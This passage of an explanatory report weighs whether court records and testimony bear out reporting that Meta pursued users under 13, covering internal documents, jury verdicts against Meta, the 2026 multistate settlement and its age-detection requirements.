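Frances Haugen testified before the same subcommittee on 5 October. She said children under 13 were on Facebook's platforms "in far greater numbers than anyone is aware", a statement Luján later quoted to the company. She wanted the company to publish its methods for detecting them, but Meta refused, saying that details would help people evade detection. Haugen also said she would be surprised if Facebook stopped working on Instagram Kids. When Mosseri testified on 8 December, he would not promise to end the project permanently and committed only to requiring a parent's consent if the company ever built it.

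By then, Roll Call (2021) reported, members of both parties had vowed at the September hearing to stop companies from targeting children online. Markey had reintroduced the Kids Internet Design and Safety Act, or KIDS Act, there with Blumenthal. It would have banned follower counts, autoplay and push alerts for children, limited influencer marketing aimed at them, and prohibited platforms from amplifying harmful and violent content to them. The bill would have imposed several of the limits that Facebook had declined to promise. Davis would not say whether the company supported it.

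The KIDS Act did not pass before that Congress ended in January 2023, and neither did a bill from Senator Josh Hawley to make social media companies liable for harm to children. Markey wanted to update COPPA to cover teenagers up to 16. The Senate passed a version of this update by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, in a package with other online safety rules, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. The FTC's amendments of April 2025 could not extend COPPA to teenagers, because only Congress can raise the age limit of 13.

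## Have later court records borne the report out?

Records from lawsuits against Meta mostly bear the report out. They support Wells and Horwitz's account of why the company wanted preteens, and they add a good deal about the children already on Instagram. But no judge or jury has decided whether Meta tried to recruit children under 13.

The largest of these lawsuits is the multistate case, which the attorneys general of 33 states brought in federal court in October 2023. School districts are suing Meta in the same court, and New Mexico and many families have sued in state courts. When the California Attorney General's Office announced the multistate suit, it cited an internal document from the Journal's 2021 reporting. But the states had also obtained confidential material in their own investigation, so their evidence was not limited to what Frances Haugen had time to copy. That evidence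 is selective in a different way, because lawyers quote the passages that hurt the other side most.

### Children already on Instagram

In 2015 Meta estimated that 4 million children under 13 were on Instagram, which it put at about 30% of American 10-to-12-year-olds. Tech Brew repeated the 4 million figure in its coverage of the New Mexico trial. The two figures are roughly consistent, since the country had about 12 million children of those ages. The share is much higher than the 11% in the 2020 Pew survey of parents, which covered slightly younger children.

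The 2015 estimate makes Meta's reply to Senator Klobuchar, that it had "limited applicable information", look evasive. She had asked only about the previous 18 months, so the estimate does not prove the reply false, but it shows that Meta had been able to make one despite the ban.

But an overall estimate does not give Meta actual knowledge of any particular child, so reports about individual accounts matter more under COPPA. In their complaint, the states alleged that Meta received more than 1.1 million reports of under-13s on Instagram between early 2019 and mid-2023, through its app and a web form. They said it disabled "only a fraction" of those accounts and went on collecting the children's data without their parents' consent. They also quoted the line "we do very little to keep U13s off our platform" from a 2018 internal document. Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does ‘very little’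 to keep underage users off* includes these passages and an allegation that Meta's researchers took care not to find under-13s in their studies.

A million reports may represent fewer than a million children, because several people can report the same account and some reports are mistaken or malicious. Meta's removal figures don't disprove the states' claim, because the company may have found many of the removed accounts by other means and left reported ones alone. Meta's enforcement could also have improved between the 2018 admission and Mosseri's defence of that enforcement three years later.

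According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta’s Dispute Over Addicted Kids Reignites Age-Proofing Fight*, the states argued that Meta banned children under 13, which spared it from asking their parents for consent, and then essentially ignored the ones who got in. Meta told the Associated Press that the complaint misrepresented its work on teenagers' safety and that checking ages was difficult for the whole industry.

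Testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, gave the states' theory some support when the multistate case went to trial in August 2026. Asked how the company regarded users under 13, he answered, "The attitude in particular on Instagram was 'Don't ask, don't tell.'" Ortutay (2026) reported in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* that Béjar had found "tens of thousands" of under-13s on Instagram through his own research. He told jurors that their presence was common knowledge at Meta. He said the company had sophisticated systems for detecting fake accounts but "no goals, no metrics" for finding and checking users it suspected of being under 13.

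Béjar worked on safety at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021, so he was there for much of the period the preteen report covers. But "don't ask, don't tell" was his impression of an attitude, and he did not attribute it to a written policy. Meta rejected the states' claims and said the evidence at trial would show its commitment to safety. The trial ended a week after his testimony, probably before Meta had presented much of its defence.

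### "We must bring them in as tweens"

The most direct evidence that Meta wanted children on its apps, and didn't just know they were there, is a line from an internal 2018 document: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Mark Lanier, who represented a young woman suing over harm from social media, questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the line before a Los Angeles jury in February 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, Lanier argued that it undercut Meta's policies.

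The line is hard to reconcile with Mosseri's denial if its author meant bringing tweens onto Instagram. But the author could also have meant winning them over before they became teenagers with a lawful product for tweens, such as Messenger Kids. The line alone is not enough to tell which.

The same doubt applies to a 2017 briefing from the litigation that described under-13s as critical to gaining users when they turned 13. The briefing fits the plan to move children from Messenger Kids to Instagram as they grew up. Another document is a chat in which an employee compared the pursuit of 11-year-olds to tobacco marketing. The chat is good evidence that some staff thought the company was after 11-year-olds and found this distasteful, but weaker evidence of what executives had decided, since employees can misunderstand a strategy or exaggerate it to each other.

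In *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), school districts used similar internal records to argue that their claims should go to trial. Meta replied that the plaintiffs had selected quotations to mislead. That is a fair warning about a legal brief, though Meta could weaken the plaintiffs’ criticism by publishing more of the surrounding text.

Lanier also showed Zuckerberg documents that he said contained goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram. This could be the most damaging evidence, because Instagram had no version for 10-year-olds and nothing Wells and Horwitz quoted went so far. If the documents set a target specifically for 10-year-olds, that would effectively be recruitment, but a general target with usage broken down by age would be much weaker evidence of intent. Zuckerberg told the court that he didn't remember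 the context of an email from more than ten years ago.

Another of Lanier's exhibits was a 2020 document on how often 11-year-olds came back. Michigan Public reported that they were four times as likely as older users to keep returning to Facebook, but other accounts differ on which app the figure concerned and what was being compared. By every account, Meta had measured the behaviour of users it took to be 11, which casts some doubt on Davis's assurance to senators that such children were not on Instagram. "I thought y'all didn't have any of those?" Lanier asked. The figure doesn't show whether Meta tried to attract more of them, and the company might have worked out their ages only later.

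Zuckerberg repeatedly objected to the questioning, telling Lanier, "You're mischaracterizing what I'm saying." He said the company had discussed a version of Instagram for under-13s but never built it, which matches the public history of Instagram Kids. But Lanier was not quite accusing the company of launching a children's app.

The New Mexico trial produced an older document, a draft presentation from 2016 called "The Teens Team". In it, employees identified ages 5 to 11, when children were least active online, as an "unmet need". Their ideas for under-13s included a Santa messaging bot, a "Tamagotchi Pet" and a children's video app, and one slide read: "For U13 kids, we should build Facebook One." They also listed an increase in time spent by under-13s as a goal. Tech Brew, which first reported the presentation, noted that it included figures on children as young as 3. Meta replied that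 those figures were public research by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and that it had never launched any of the ideas.

The presentation supports the Journal report's central claim that Facebook's ambitions for children went well beyond the products the public knew about. It also shows that those ambitions date back to at least 2016, a year before the earliest documents Wells and Horwitz quoted. But "Facebook One" would have been a separate platform for children, so it is weak evidence that the company wanted them on its main apps.

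### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Meta lost two jury trials in March 2026, and neither jury had to decide whether the company recruited preteens.

Lanier's client in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old known in court as Kaley, said she had started using social media at 6 and joined Instagram, underage, at 9. She argued that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters had hooked her and worsened her depression and body-image problems. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, said that the accusations oversimplified young people's mental health and that social media did not directly cause their illnesses. Jurors held Meta and YouTube liable and awarded $6 million. Lanier had used the documents about tweens to argue that Meta had always wanted users as young as possible, but jurors could find that the apps' design had harmed Kaley whether or not Meta had wanted her there at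 9.

In its case against Meta, New Mexico accused the company of misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were and of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. After a seven-week trial, the jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and ordered it to pay $375 million, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million in major child safety trial* (2026). Meta had argued that families, schools, state officials and the predators shared the responsibility.

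The multistate case came closest to putting the treatment of under-13s before a jury, because it included claims under COPPA. The rest of the 217-page complaint concerned features harmful to young users and deception about them, according to the summary in a court order on FindLaw. Before the trial, Meta asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the states' COPPA, deception and unfairness claims. The states sought a ruling in their favour on parts of the COPPA and deception claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard both motions on 15 April 2026. After the trial began, the Associated Press still described the collection of children's data as part of the case, so Meta had apparently not got rid of the COPPA claims. The two sides settled before the jury reached them.

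In April 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook had failed to keep under-13s off their services, in breach of the EU's Digital Services Act. If the Commission confirms the findings, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### The settlement

The states and Meta announced their agreement on 26 August 2026, eight days into a trial that was due to last about six weeks. The agreement needed court approval (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day, after a hearing in which she pressed the lawyers on its details (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*), and she entered final judgment (MLex, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*, 2026).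 Fifty-one attorneys general joined, including those of the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas were the only states that did not.

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability, and the agreement is not a finding that the company broke COPPA. Other plaintiffs, including the school districts, can still pursue their own claims, but they generally cannot use the agreement as evidence against Meta.

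PPC Land calculates in *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) that Meta must pay at least $12.2 billion over ten years and could pay up to $17.2 billion. About $459 million of the minimum settles an unrelated dispute over user data shared with outside companies. Meta would owe the additional $5 billion or so only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits on teenagers' use and the most profitable of them also take on comparable payments. Meta (2026) publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the limits, saying they would be truly effective only if its peers joined.

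Most of the new rules concern teenagers, with a default limit of two hours a day and a block on use between midnight and 6am. The terms on younger children are in Section II.A.6(b) of the agreement. As of December 2026, Meta has not yet reached any of the main deadlines:

- **Late February 2027:** Meta must have several methods of detection in place. It must look for other accounts that probably belong to a child it has identified, check the friends of users it removes for more under-13s, and offer a simpler way to report underage accounts in the app.
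- **Late August 2027:** It must have built and tested a prototype model that predicts which users are under 13. It must then set a target for how many underage accounts it will find and remove in the second year.
- **Late August 2028:** It must have run the model on all accounts.

Meta must also certify its removals every year, and an independent auditor will check how it counted them.

Another rule could make a difference sooner. When Meta reviews an account that may belong to a child, it must check posts, comments and other activity for signs of the user's age. If it finds none, it must presume that the user is under 13, unless there is reliable evidence that the report was malicious. A child can no longer keep a reported account just by posting nothing that reveals her age. This rule addresses the states' complaint about reported accounts more directly than the prediction model does.

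The removal targets are less strict. Meta sets them itself, though the auditor will tell the states whether they are reasonable. If the company misses a target, it must explain why in writing and describe how it plans to change the model.

To train the model to recognise children, Meta needs data from accounts it knows belong to children. COPPA would ordinarily require Meta to get parental consent or delete that data, so the attorneys general gave up their child-privacy claims over the data needed for training. Meta's duty to build the prototype depends on this release, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. Meta may not use the data for advertising, marketing or tuning its algorithms. The FTC was not a party to the agreement, so the states could not give up its claims.

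This exchange is sensible, though uncomfortable. Meta now has to look closely at its users' ages, and in return the states will not sue it for keeping the information it needs to do that.

California's list of the terms doesn't mention a future product for under-13s. The settlement is about removing children from the ordinary apps, and Meta could presumably still revive Instagram Kids if it obtained parents' consent.

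### Critics of the deal

In an interview with Fortune (2026), New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, compared the settlement unfavourably with his own state's case. He had already won a verdict, so he had less reason than other attorneys general to accept a compromise.

Privacy advocates mostly objected to what the agreement left unchanged. In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, argued that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and will still profit from holding young people's attention. The privacy group EPIC called the deal an important step forward but wanted stricter limits on the personal data that platforms use to shape feeds for users of all ages. Kopp's objection is also relevant to the preteen report, since the company still has the same reasons for wanting lifelong users.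 For children under 13, though, the more immediate test is whether Meta finds and removes their accounts.

### Preteens on Quest headsets

Instagram still has no version for under-13s, but Meta has since opened its Quest virtual-reality headsets to children aged 10 to 12, through accounts that a parent sets up and controls. It announced the change in June 2023. Tech Brew's description of Messenger Kids as the company's only under-13 product is therefore correct only if it means products made specifically for children.

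The headset accounts resemble what Mosseri had proposed for Instagram, because both are for the same age group and put a parent in charge. They also resemble the April 2021 blog post's plan to tailor products to different ages.
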